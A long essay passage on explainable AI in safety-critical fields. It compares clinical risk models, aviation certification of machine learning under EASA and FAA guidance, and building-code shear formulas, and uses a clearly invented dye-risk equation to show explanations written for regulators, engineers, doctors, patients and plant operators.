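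### False reassurance about a single patient

*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) is the best-known criticism of explanations for medical AI. A heat map over a chest X-ray shows which area influenced a model's output, but not whether the model responded to an infection, the edge of the heart or a mark left by the equipment. Doctors tend to assume that it responded to whatever they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that such explanations can help developers study a model's general behaviour but can't justify a decision about one patient. They would rather rely on thorough testing, as London does.

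Rudin would reply that people should use a model that needs no separate explanation, which answers part of the criticism. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists seven faults that make explanations harmful. An explanation may be unfaithful to the model, for example, or unstable, so that running the method twice gives different reasons. A symbolic model avoids both faults because its formula is both the model and the explanation. But other faults on the list, such as too much detail or a form that the user can't understand, apply to a long equation as much as to a SHAP plot.

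Martens and colleagues share much of Ghassemi's worry, including the risk that a doctor follows bad advice because the explanation fits what the doctor already believes. But they reject the idea that explanations are useless, since people want them for different purposes. A developer who wants to fix a model can learn from explanations of thousands of predictions, even if each explanation is unreliable. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* similarly recommends comparing the inputs that contributed most to correct predictions with those that contributed most to incorrect ones.

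Other researchers have tried to improve explanations of single cases. The systematic review of medical imaging describes an experiment with 118 people, some of whom saw counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would have changed the AI's answer. Those people reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction with the system than people who saw two kinds of conventional explanation. But the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust is a benefit only if the system is reliable.

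Readable models can also give false reassurance about a single patient, because it is easy to forget how much a clear formula leaves out. The woman with three points on the seizure score can see exactly how her 50% risk was calculated. About half of patients with her score will have a seizure, and the formula can't predict whether she will be one of them.

### At the bedside

Clinicians' advice to colleagues focuses on evidence. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, none about how the calculation works. The questions include which decision the tool would change, whether researchers studied similar patients, and who bears the consequences when it is wrong. On this view, a tool that predicts "deterioration" is not ready for use if nobody can say what a nurse should do differently when the alert appears.

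The man with an estimated GFR of 19.7 is just below the transplant referral threshold of 20, and his doctor has to decide whether to refer him. About 87% of estimates are within 30% of the measured value, so his true GFR could easily be anywhere from 15 to 28, with perhaps a one in eight chance of being outside that range. Repeating the calculation by hand would give 19.7 again. The doctor needs to know that the estimate is too uncertain to decide the referral alone and that a cystatin C test would improve it.

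The formula is still useful for one bedside task, checking whether an input is wrong or doesn't suit the patient. If a laboratory's estimate suddenly halves, a doctor who knows that it depends on creatinine, age and sex will check the creatinine. A list of the inputs and their effects would be nearly as useful.

### What a patient needs to consent

Patients have a different decision to make. The same man must choose between a transplant, with its operation and lifelong drugs, and continuing with other treatment. He needs to know what is likely to happen to people like him under each option and how certain those predictions are. He should also know if a model played a large part in the recommendation, but knowing the exponent it applies to his creatinine won't help him choose.

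A formula may also be an answer to the wrong question. Martens and colleagues point out that asking why a system refused someone credit is different from asking why that person is not creditworthy. The kidney equation shows that the man's estimate is low because his creatinine is high. He probably wants to know why his kidneys are failing and whether he can do anything about it, but the equation doesn't include the causes of kidney failure. A patient who took it literally might think that lowering his creatinine would cure him.

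Many people prefer accuracy to explanation in medicine when they have to choose. In *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (2021), van der Veer and colleagues asked two British citizens' juries of 18 people each to compare hypothetical AI systems in which greater accuracy came with less explanation. The jurors favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors to patients, but valued explanation at least as much for recruitment and criminal justice. They knew how accurate each system was, which real patients seldom do. Rudin would also object that the choice is often unnecessary. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that patients would want a less accurate model just because people can understand how it works.

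Under American rules, patients are not expected to check a model themselves. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a medical device, however clear its reasoning is. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that supports a shared decision by estimating the risk of death and complications after a lung transplant, but a health professional has to review the estimate.

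The kidney patients who regained waiting time show how this division of labour can work. According to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, transplant programmes had to find the affected patients, recalculate their estimates and apply on their behalf. Good Morning America reported on one patient, a woman named Evans, who was shocked to receive a letter about it. Her waiting time officially started in April 2019, but under the new calculation it would have started in 2015. She could tell from those two dates how much waiting time she had lost under the old equation, without working through it herself, because other people had the formula and a duty to use it.

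## What do aviation and structural engineering ask of a model?

Like patients, airline passengers and people who live in concrete buildings depend on models they never see and leave the checking to specialists. Aviation regulators certify a design before it flies and are now working out how to certify machine learning. Structural engineers can't load a finished building until it breaks, so they rely on formulas that committees have fitted to laboratory tests and printed in design codes.

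### Why aviation needs new rules

Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that this fails for a neural network because its behaviour comes from its training and weights, which no requirement specifies. The paper also describes the problem as a loss of determinism, which is misleading because a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input.

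A fitted equation has the same gap. A programmer can check line by line that the code matches the KAN equation for critical heat flux, but can't trace one of the equation's constants, 0.4537, to any requirement. Printing the equation makes the step from formula to code traceable, but the step from requirement to formula is still statistical.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would probably treat such an equation as machine learning, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gives regression as an example. EASA uses the term "symbolic AI" for systems that reason from a store of facts and rules. Adelard's report for the British nuclear regulator makes the same distinction.

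EASA's texts are still proposals and guidance. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that a second proposal will connect these specifications to existing aviation rules. In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026). Comments on the draft closed on August 12.

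### One explanation for the certifier, another for the pilot

The 2024 concept paper separates two kinds of explanation by audience. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need what EASA calls development and post-operations explainability. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need operational explainability.

For the first group, the company applying for approval lists everyone who needs an explanation, with their roles and expected expertise, and works out what each needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the case that the model has no unintended behaviour. They may cover the whole model or a single output.

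A short equation does well on this part because it explains the whole model. A certifier who read the KAN equation for fuel temperature could spot its backwards trend for conductivity, which is the kind of unintended behaviour that EASA wants applicants to rule out. But EASA also says the system should indicate how confident it is in each output and monitor whether its inputs are within the range and distribution it was designed for, and no equation contains these functions. Monitoring the distribution could catch a case like the one where the KAN equation put the critical heat flux at a sixth of its true value even though every input was in range.

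Investigators need records that show the order of inputs and outputs before an accident, any unexpected behaviour, and any moment when communication between the AI and the crew broke down. An aircraft stores these data in a crashworthy memory that keeps them without power, and the applicant supplies the tools to make them readable. Airlines and manufacturers also use recorded data to look for deviations in daily service and gradual changes in the inputs since the design was approved.

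Pilots get much less detail. In one of EASA's examples, an AI assistant recommends an airport to divert to. Depending on the situation, its explanation might include the goal, the factors it weighed, the source of its weather data, and how it traded fuel against safety. The explanation is adequate if the pilot can use it to judge whether the advice is appropriate. An experienced pilot may want less explanation than a novice, and any pilot in an emergency wants a short one.

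The timing of an explanation depends on what the system is about to do. If it can lower the landing gear, it should inform the crew first, because the gear changes how the aircraft flies. When an action must happen within seconds, EASA sees no benefit in explaining it in real time, so the explanation can come afterwards. Pilots should also be able to ask for more explanation. A crew that has learned in training how the system works can often interpret its actions unaided.

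The demand for operational explanations grows with the authority given to the AI, until there is nobody left to receive them:

| Level | What the AI does | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Sharpens what a person perceives, such as nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing design rules |
| 1B | Helps a person to decide, for example on a diversion | Enough to use the advice in a decision |
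| 2A | Carries out its share of an agreed division of work | Feedback on its decisions and actions |
| 2B | Shares a goal with the person, like a virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and dispute a plan |
| 3A | Acts alone, but a person can override it | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B | Acts with no operator | Nothing |

EASA expects applicants to need development explainability at every level, and the amount depends mainly on how serious a failure would be. A fully autonomous aircraft would need no explanation for a pilot but a very thorough one for the certifier. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the June draft, reports that the draft keeps the same two kinds of explanation.

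### Explanations come after testing

EASA doesn't treat explanation as a substitute for evidence of performance. Its concept paper calls explainability "impractical" without prior confidence that the model works as intended, and that confidence comes from controls on the data, the training and the tests. *Explainable AI* (2026) gives explanation a larger role. It argues that certification by performance alone, unlike certification by performance and explanation together, leaves people unsure where a model stops being valid and why it fails. That is a fair criticism of relying on test scores alone, but the monitoring EASA calls for addresses part of the problem without anyone having to understand the model.

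EASA lists explanation as one of several influences on trust, along with the operator's experience of the system and how predictable it is. If an explanation includes a warning that the AI is malfunctioning, the pilot's trust should fall. In the apartment price experiments, too, a warning about unusual cases helped more than a display of the model's weights. EASA (2026) adds, in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that keeping a human "in the loop" is not enough.

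The concept paper has extra requirements for surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slower physics calculations. Most of the KAN equations would count as surrogates, because seven of the eight nuclear datasets came wholly or partly from such calculations. The applicant first has to establish how accurate the original calculation is, then account for the uncertainty the surrogate adds, because the surrogate is "another step away from reality". If the physics code is typically off by 3% from experiments and the equation is off by 4% from the code, and the two errors are unrelated, the equation is typically off by √(3² + 4²) = 5% from experiments. Panczyk and colleagues report only the equivalent of the 4%, which is the equation's error relative to the code.

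### The American approach and the missing standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its own roadmap for AI safety in 2024. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Learned AI fits existing certification much better because inspectors can test the version that will fly. An equation printed in a manual is the clearest example of learned AI, but a neural network with frozen weights qualifies just as well. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people and companies who build and operate it.

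Both regulators want industry to agree on the detailed methods. The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE have been writing a joint standard (EUROCAE's ED-324) for certifying machine learning in aircraft and ground equipment. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it as still under development, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives December 2026 as the target. Until it is finished, applicants have to settle more of the details with the regulator case by case.

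According to mefby, the June draft could also let an AI that demonstrably makes flying safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a component fails, and has given no credit for accidents it prevents. The change would make it somewhat easier to approve a system that is hard to explain but clearly saves lives.

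### A fitted formula inside the building code

Structural engineers have relied on fitted equations for much longer. One of the best known predicts when a concrete beam will fail in shear. This failure usually happens along a sloping crack near a support, often suddenly. Steel loops called stirrups hold such cracks together. Codes require stirrups in most beams, so the formula for concrete without them matters mainly for slabs, footings and retaining walls.

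The 2004 version of Eurocode 2, the European code for concrete, gives the shear force that a beam without stirrups or axial load can resist as:

V = 0.18·k·(100ρf)^(1/3)·b·d / 1.5, where k = 1 + √(200/d), up to a maximum of 2

Here b is the beam's width and d is the depth from the compressed face to the main steel, both in millimetres. The concrete strength f is in megapascals (MPa), and ρ is the area of the main steel divided by b·d. The 1.5 is a safety factor.

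For a beam 300 mm wide and 500 mm deep, with 30 MPa concrete and 1% steel, k is 1.63 and the cube root of 100 × 0.01 × 30 is 3.11. The shear stress at failure is therefore 0.18 × 1.63 × 3.11 = 0.91 MPa. Multiplying by 300 × 500 gives 137 kilonewtons (kN), and dividing by 1.5 leaves 91 kN for design.

An engineer can see from the cube root in this formula that doubling the steel raises the strength by 26%. With no steel, the formula gives a strength of zero, which is wrong because plain concrete has some strength. The code therefore sets a minimum, 60 kN for this beam, and stops counting steel above 2%. The committee added these limits by hand because the fitted formula doesn't behave sensibly everywhere.

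Rough crack surfaces, the main bars and the uncracked concrete all carry some of the force, but the formula has no separate term for any of them, so it doesn't show why the beam fails.

### How safety factors absorb the scatter

The 91 kN is well below the strength engineers expect. The 30 MPa is a deliberately low value that about 95% of samples should exceed, and the code gives an average of 38 MPa. With 38 MPa and no safety factor, the formula gives 148 kN. Engineers also multiply the loads, by 1.35 for permanent ones such as the building's own weight and by 1.5 for variable ones such as people and furniture. If the two kinds of load are equal, a beam that just meets the code carries about 64 kN in normal use, so its expected strength is 2.3 times its load.

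That margin is large because beams that look identical fail at quite different loads. Suppose the real strengths follow a bell curve centred on 148 kN with a standard deviation of 20%. About 3% of beams would be weaker than 91 kN, and one of those would fail only if its load also rose far above normal. With a formula whose scatter was only 10%, engineers could allow 120 kN with the same 3% of beams falling below it. A better equation could therefore save concrete and steel in every slab where shear governs the design.

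### What a better fit leaves out

Since at least the early 2000s, researchers have used genetic programming, the kind of evolutionary search that PySR performs, to propose new shear formulas. These usually fit the existing tests at least as closely as a formula whose form a committee fixed decades ago, because the search can use any form. But most laboratory beams are small, because large ones are expensive to build and break, while the slabs for which the formula matters most can be several metres thick.

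Suppose a program is fitted only to tests of beams between 200 and 600 mm deep, whose strengths follow the 2004 formula apart from random scatter. It might return 2.16 − 0.00103d instead of k = 1 + √(200/d). This expression is one node shorter and stays within 3% of k over that range, so with a scatter of 20%, engineers could not reliably distinguish the two using a few hundred tests. But it predicts that a beam 2.1 m deep has no strength and that a deeper one has negative strength.

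A committee would immediately catch a formula that predicted a negative strength, but an unsafe error in a real formula took decades to correct. In 1955, part of the roof of a US Air Force warehouse in Ohio collapsed when beams failed in shear. The American Concrete Institute's code later adopted a new formula for shear strength, 0.17·√f·b·d in metric units, which makes the stress at failure the same for a beam of any depth. Japanese tests in the 1980s, on beams up to 3 m deep, showed that this stress falls considerably as beams get deeper. The American code added a term for size in 2019.

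The table compares the stress at failure for the same concrete and steel at two depths. The values exclude safety factors, and those from the 2023 formula are for concrete with stones of up to 16 mm. Some codes' formulas are more cautious than others, so the last column is the fairest comparison.

| Formula | 500 mm deep | 3,000 mm deep | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| American code, before 2019 | 0.93 MPa | 0.93 MPa | None |
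| American code, 2019 | 0.64 MPa | 0.31 MPa | 52% |
| Eurocode 2, 2004 | 0.91 MPa | 0.70 MPa | 23% |
| Eurocode 2, 2023 | 0.82 MPa | 0.45 MPa | 45% |

The old American formula visibly had no term for size, but engineers had to test large beams to learn how much that mattered. The 2004 Eurocode formula includes size but predicts only half the fall in strength that the newer formulas do, because its size factor, k, levels off at 1 for very deep beams. The 2023 formula comes from a theory of how a crack transfers less force as it widens, which gives a reason to expect strength to keep falling beyond the largest beam tested. A formula from symbolic regression would need some comparable support before a committee could rely on it for a 3 m slab.

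Units are a smaller obstacle. The 0.18 in the 2004 formula works only with megapascals and would have to become about 5.0 for pounds per square inch. The code's own formula would therefore fail the strict standard that physicists apply to a new law. Committees accept constants like this as long as the units are stated, but they would want a replacement formula never to predict lower strength for extra steel or stronger concrete.

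They would also have to set new safety factors, and a low error on a database of small beams would not justify smaller safety factors for large slabs. They have to consider existing structures too. For a slab 3 m thick with 1% steel, the 2019 American formula gives a third of the strength the old one gave, so an engineer assessing an old foundation may have to decide whether to strengthen it. If the formula changed each time someone refitted it, as KAN equations often do, engineers would face that question again with every new edition of the code.

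### Evidence before use

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) argues that regulation should move away from investigating safety after accidents and towards having manufacturers show that a system is safe enough before broad use. It also suggests review boards, like those that approve experiments on people, to examine a company's plans in advance and again as the work develops.

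The FAA usually gets involved early in the development of a safety system, whereas the American road safety regulator tends to join near the end. The committee finds that governments have made real progress on AI guidance, but that this guidance alone can't meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems.

The committee is wary of relying on a human supervisor. It notes that many AI tools for medical imaging only advise a doctor, who remains responsible for the patient's safety. It thinks most safety-critical fields can't work that way, because their systems should be shown to be safe before deployment, without counting on someone to step in. If that is right, an explanation for the operator can add protection but can't be the main evidence that a system is safe.

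The National Academies want the public to know the risks and benefits of these systems rather than trust them broadly, and regard standards and regulation as important support for public confidence. This is more realistic than expecting people to gain confidence from the model itself. Hardly anyone who walks across a concrete floor has read the shear formula, and reading it would not tell them whether the builder put in the right steel.

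### Understanding, testing and margin

Aviation relies most on testing. Manufacturers build many copies of the same aircraft, so they can test the design thoroughly, record how it behaves in service and correct it. Regulators want engineers to understand a model well enough to find its faults, but they accept that nobody will follow every step of a neural network's computation. The safety margin comes mostly from limits on where the AI may operate, monitors that detect when it exceeds those limits, and a person or another system that can take over.

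Structural engineers have fewer chances to correct a mistake, because most buildings are one of a kind and a mistake may stay hidden until the building first carries its full design load. They test parts of structures in laboratories and add a safety margin for the remaining uncertainty. Understanding matters most when a design is larger than anything tested, because a safety factor based on small beams may not be big enough. Under the American safety factors in use shortly before 2019, with equal permanent and variable loads, a slab that just met the code had a calculated strength of about 1.9 times its load. For a slab 3 m thick, the old formula gave about three times the strength that the 2019 formula gives, so such a slab may have had little or no margin.

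## How can one model be explained to a regulator, an engineer, a clinician and a patient?

A useful explanation starts from what its audience has to do. Any engineer could read the old American shear formula, but one designing a deep slab also needed to know the size of the largest beam tested. The building's owner needed to know only whether the slab was safe.

An invented model will serve as the example. Before some heart scans, doctors inject a dye that shows up on X-rays. The dye can injure the kidneys, and a hospital has used symbolic regression to find an equation for the risk:

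risk (%) = 2 + 3V/G + 3D

V is the volume of dye in millilitres, G is the patient's kidney function (estimated GFR) in millilitres per minute, and D is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. A woman with diabetes has a GFR of 50, and her doctor plans to use 150 ml of dye. Her predicted risk is 2 + 9 + 3 = 14%.

### Sorting audiences by role or by knowledge

The engineering association IEEE sorts audiences by role in P7001, its standard for autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, and Winfield, Watson and colleagues (2022) published the final version as *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. It has five groups:

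| Group | What the group needs |
|---|---|
| Users | A simple way to find out what the system is doing and why |
| The public and bystanders | To know that they are dealing with a machine, and what data it collects |
| Safety certifiers | Evidence of how the maker tested the system, and sometimes its code and training data |
| Accident investigators | A record of events before the accident and, ideally, of the system's internal decisions |
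| Lawyers and expert witnesses | The investigators' findings, and evidence of how the company manages quality |

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) gives each group its own scale from 0 to 5. On the scale for users, level 1 is general information about how the system works, and level 2 makes that information interactive. At level 3 the system can answer "why?", at level 4 it can answer "what if?", and at level 5 it continuously adapts its explanations to the user. A leaflet about the dye equation would reach level 1. Programmers could easily add the "what if?" answers of level 4 by recalculating the equation with different inputs. But an assessor checks only whether the feature exists, so a system could reach level 4 with answers that nobody understands.

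Clinicians and patients don't fit well into these groups. P7001 treats users as non-experts, but a heart specialist is an expert, and the patient never uses the software. *Artificial intelligence explainability* separates the expert user from the person who receives the prediction, and also specifies when each audience needs an explanation. Regulators need one before anyone uses the system, investigators need one after an accident, and the doctor and patient need one when they make the decision.

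*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) sorts people by what they know and what they want to do. It distinguishes formal knowledge from textbooks, practical knowledge of tools, and personal knowledge from experience. A person may have any of these kinds of knowledge about machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. A patient who has lived with kidney disease for 20 years may know nothing about equations but a lot about what kidney failure is like. The scheme also lists objectives that people in different roles share, such as improving a model, acting on its output or contesting a decision. Sorting people this way is more useful than going by job title when deciding what to put in an explanation, but it takes more work because someone has to find out what people know.

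Interviews also give reason to doubt that a person's role determines which explanation they want. *Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 18 professionals who had built or used AI and autonomous systems. All but two had experience in more than one role, and people in different roles sometimes wanted the same explanation. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. Many preferred to try the system on different cases, ask the developers questions, and find out what data it had learned from and how it fails. Five complained that explanations were always too shallow or too detailed. The participants all had postgraduate degrees, though, so the study doesn't show that patients and regulators want the same things.

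Even people who know a business can misjudge what explanations an audience wants. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* describes a system for deciding how much a car manufacturer should contribute to a repair as a gesture of goodwill. The researchers expected staff to like rule-based explanations because the staff already worked with a rule-based system. Staff instead preferred text and a ranking of the inputs, possibly because the old rules had become too complicated. The researchers also expected managers to want an overview of the model, but managers, like everyone else, preferred to look at specific cases.

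Some needs do differ, however. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, a regulator may want to know whether a hiring model is unfairly influenced by sex or race, a doctor whether a medical model relies on something with no biological relevance, and a developer which inputs the model uses. The paper argues that no single explanation can answer all three questions. The dye equation answers only the developer's question, because its three inputs are visible. The doctor would need to know how the hospital collected the data. The regulator would need results for each group of patients, because a formula with no term for race can still be less accurate for one race than another, as the kidney equation was.

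### The gist and the detail

Broniatowski's report for NIST uses a psychological theory called fuzzy-trace theory to explain why people with the same information decide differently. According to the theory, people store both the literal detail, such as "14%", and the gist, which is its basic meaning for them, such as "there is a real risk". They prefer to decide using the simplest gist that still separates their options, often the difference between some and none. If both options carry some risk, they compare which has more, and they use exact numbers only if that isn't enough.

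Experts rely on gist more than novices do, at least in their own field. In Broniatowski's example, one model identifies malicious online behaviour correctly 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A novice would choose the first, but a computer scientist who knows that half the cases are malicious would see that it is hardly better than tossing a coin. The second is more useful because reversing its answers would make it right 73.3% of the time.

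Broniatowski also gives a detailed version and a gist version of advice against antibiotics. The detailed version lists the patient's symptoms, multiplies each by its weight, and arrives at a 5–10% chance of a bacterial infection. The gist is that antibiotics will almost certainly not help, may have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by encouraging resistance. An experienced doctor might still prescribe them to an especially vulnerable patient as a precaution, which is reasoning the weights don't include.

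If the theory is right, experts and non-experts both want to base their decisions on the gist, but experts can work it out from the detail. A heart specialist who sees 14% will probably think "enough to use less dye" and won't care whether the figure is 13% or 15%. The patient needs someone to tell her what 14% means. Broniatowski similarly objects to the idea that simple models are automatically interpretable, because he thinks it assumes that users know enough about data science to make sense of a tree or a weighted sum.

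Researchers have not yet properly tested how to explain one readable model to different audiences. *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned experiment in which medical students and doctors decide whether to prescribe antibiotics with help from a decision tree or a logistic regression. Some would receive a detailed explanation of the model, some would receive its gist from a clinical or computer science perspective, and some would have no model. The researchers expected people with a weaker grasp of the gist to follow the model more, even when it was wrong. They had not yet run a pilot when they presented the plan in June 2025.

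### Choosing the equation first

A symbolic regression program returns equations of several lengths, but a hospital should give patients and doctors the same one, because two equations can give the same patient different risks. Suppose a third of the patients have diabetes, and diabetes is unrelated to their kidney function and the amount of dye. Without the diabetes term, the best equation is risk = 3 + 3V/G, which has seven nodes instead of 11. It is easier to read, but its predictions are one percentage point higher for patients without diabetes and two points lower for those with it. The woman's risk would be 12% in her leaflet and 14% on her doctor's screen.

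The shorter equation is a different model, and its errors are concentrated in particular patients. The hospital should choose one equation, test it, and base every explanation on it. That equation can be a shorter one if the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

The people who will read the equation can help choose it. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, Virgolin and colleagues let the user influence the search while it runs. The user repeatedly sees two candidate formulas and clicks on the more readable one. A small neural network learns to predict these choices from six features of each formula, including its number of symbols, operations and constants. The search looks for equations that are accurate and that the network predicts the user will find readable. To reduce the number of clicks needed, the program shows the user the formulas for which the network's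 predictions are least certain. The program starts from the survey-based readability formula, so the search can still run if the user rarely answers.

Virgolin and colleagues tried this with 61 people on two real datasets. The network learned very different ideas of readability from different people, and participants tended to prefer the resulting formulas to those from searches with a fixed measure. Results were less encouraging in a later study by Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues (2024), *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, in which people compared formulas without knowing which ones their own clicks had shaped. After giving only a little feedback, participants tended to prefer the ready-made formulas. The researchers suggest collecting feedback for longer.

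Both studies measured which formula people liked, which may not be the one that helps them make better decisions. Giving each user a separate equation would also be impractical for a regulated model, because every equation would need its own validation. It would be more realistic for a panel of clinicians to guide a single search for an equation before testing begins.

### Making the equation usable

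Search programs often work with inputs scaled from 0 to 1, as the KAN equations did. The dye equation might come out of the computer like this:

risk (%) = 2 + (1.5 + 7.5v)/(0.2 + g) + 3D

The variable v runs from 0 at 50 ml of dye to 1 at 300 ml, and g runs from 0 at a GFR of 20 to 1 at 120. Replacing v with (V − 50)/250 and g with (G − 20)/100 restores the units. The top of the fraction becomes 0.03V and the bottom becomes 0.01G, so the fraction simplifies to 3V/G. The two versions give identical predictions, but only the second makes it obvious that the dye's effect depends on its volume relative to how fast the kidneys filter.

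Units also help people catch mistakes. Some laboratories report GFR in millilitres per second, so a GFR of 50 millilitres per minute appears as 0.83. Entering 0.83 by mistake would give the woman a risk of about 545%.

The next step is to name groups of terms that belong together. Millilitres divided by millilitres per minute gives minutes, so V/G is the time the kidneys take to filter a volume of fluid equal to the volume of dye, which is three minutes for the woman. Calling this "clearance time" would be misleading, because the dye spreads through the body and takes hours to leave, so "dye load" is safer. A group should have a name only if it corresponds to something real. In the KAN equation for critical heat flux (CHF), three of the logarithms could reasonably be called the heat balance, but no name would accurately describe the third auxiliary expression in the equation for F-delta-H.

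A graph of risk against dye volume shows how the inputs work together. For patients with diabetes, it has a straight line for each GFR of 30, 60 and 90. At 150 ml, the risks are 20%, 12.5% and 10%, and the line for a GFR of 30 is the steepest. A doctor can see from this that reducing the dye lowers risk most for people with weak kidneys, without thinking about division.

A table of sensitivities is more precise but covers only one patient:

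| Change to the woman's case | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| 50 ml less dye | 11% |
| 50 ml more dye | 17% |
| GFR of 40 | 16% |
| GFR of 60 | 12.5% |

Her doctor shouldn't apply these numbers to other patients. For a patient with a GFR of 25, using 50 ml less dye lowers the prediction by six points instead of three.

Staff can use a points card without a computer. They round the dye load to the nearest whole number and add 1 for diabetes. The risk is 2% plus 3% for every point. The woman has 3 + 1 = 4 points, so her risk is 14%. The rounding can change a prediction by up to 1.5 percentage points, which should be printed on the card. A printed grid of dye volumes and GFRs would save staff the division.

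### Stating the limits, and what would change the answer

Suppose the hospital has tested the equation only for dye loads between 0.5 and 6. A patient with a GFR of 20 who receives 300 ml has a dye load of 15, which is outside that range even though the GFR and the volume are each within the ranges in the data. A limit on the dye load is therefore better than separate limits on the two inputs. The graph should use the same limit, so the line for a GFR of 30 should stop at 180 ml.

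Stating the error is harder for a risk than for a temperature or a heat flux. An engineer can compare a predicted CHF with a measured one, but a patient either has a kidney injury or doesn't, so the hospital has to compare predicted risks with injury rates in groups of patients. If 50 of 400 test patients with predictions between 10% and 15% had an injury, the rate was 12.5%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 16%.

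Winikoff and colleagues want an explanation to include its confidence and how far it applies. Salary might be the deciding factor in a loan application, for example, but only while the applicant's other circumstances stay within a certain range. They also list three kinds of hypothetical question: what happens when an input changes ("what if?"), what change would produce a particular result ("how to be?"), and which changes would leave the result as it is ("how to still be?"). To bring the woman's predicted risk below 10%, her doctor would have to use less than about 83 ml of dye, but could use up to 166 ml and keep it below 15%.

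A few lines of algebra can produce short, practical answers like these from a simple equation. But they describe how the prediction changes, and the patient's real risk may change differently. Doctors may use more dye in long, difficult procedures on people who are already very ill. If so, some of the extra risk comes from the illness, and using less dye would help less than the equation suggests. Only a trial, or a careful study of cause and effect, could establish how much using less dye helps.

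Whoever chooses the example can also mislead. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman it would have approved her loan if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for much less money. The bank doesn't mention that it would also have approved the loan if she were a man. Both statements are true of the model. A published equation gives some protection, because anyone can look for the term that the bank left out.

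### Four explanations of one prediction

For the regulator, the hospital might write:

> Version 1.2 estimates an adult's risk of kidney injury within three days of a heart scan with dye: risk (%) = 2 + 3V/G + 3D. We fitted it to 6,000 patients at two hospitals and tested it on 2,000 at a third. Of 400 test patients with predicted risks between 10% and 15%, 50 had an injury. The equation is valid for dye loads (V/G) from 0.5 to 6, and the software gives no result outside that range. We have not tested whether using the equation prevents injuries.

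A full submission would also define the inputs and give results for every level of risk and for different groups of patients. This version omits what a doctor should do about a high result. A regulator needs that information only to judge the intended use.

The engineer who installs the equation in the hospital's software needs instructions:

> The software must take V in millilitres, G in millilitres per minute, and D as 0 or 1. It must reject missing values and any V/G below 0.5 or above 6, and round only the final result. Tests must confirm that V = 150, G = 50, D = 1 gives 14.0, and that V = 300, G = 20, D = 0 gives an error message rather than 47. The software must store the inputs, the result and the version number.

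The engineer's instructions include nothing about whether the predictions are accurate or why diabetes matters. The engineer could follow them perfectly and still install a bad model, so someone else has to be responsible for the evidence.

The doctor has a few seconds to look at a screen:

> The model predicts a 14% risk of kidney injury. Dye load accounts for 9 percentage points and diabetes for 3; the other 2 apply to everyone. With 100 ml of dye, the predicted risk would be 11%. This patient is within the tested range. The model does not account for dehydration or other medicines that can harm the kidneys.

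This screen is close to what Gilpin and colleagues think doctors want, which is a list of factors ranked by importance, a comparison with other patients, and a way to see how the outlook changes with the inputs. It omits the formula and the test results, but the doctor should be able to open them. The last sentence on the screen is probably the most valuable, because the doctor can check for problems that the equation ignores.

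The patient's version is mostly about her choice:

> Out of 100 people like you who have this scan, we expect about 14 to have a kidney injury and 86 not to. Most of these injuries heal, but some are lasting. Without the scan, we could miss a blocked artery. The estimate is lower for people who need less dye, so you can ask whether a smaller amount, or a scan without dye, would work for you. We can show you how we calculated this.

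The explanation for patients leaves out the equation, the dye load and the size of the test. It also includes facts that are not in the equation, such as how serious the injuries are and what could happen without the scan. Clinicians have to add these from other evidence, so simplifying the formula is not enough to produce a good explanation for patients.

### What plant staff need

A nuclear plant has the same problem with different people. Suppose a correlation predicts a CHF of 3,000 kW/m² at the hottest point in the core and the actual heat flux is 2,000, so the margin is 1.50. The smallest permitted margin is 1.20. The designer needs the correlation and its error to set that limit. A maintenance engineer needs to know which sensors feed the calculation and how far a faulty one could shift it. An operator needs something more like this:

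> The margin is 1.50 and the limit is 1.20. The margin is falling by 0.05 a minute and at this rate will reach the limit in 6 minutes. The main cause is lower coolant flow. Conditions are within the tested range.

If conditions leave the tested range, the display should tell the crew that the margin is no longer reliable and refer them to a procedure that doesn't depend on it. A blank screen would be a poor response in an emergency.

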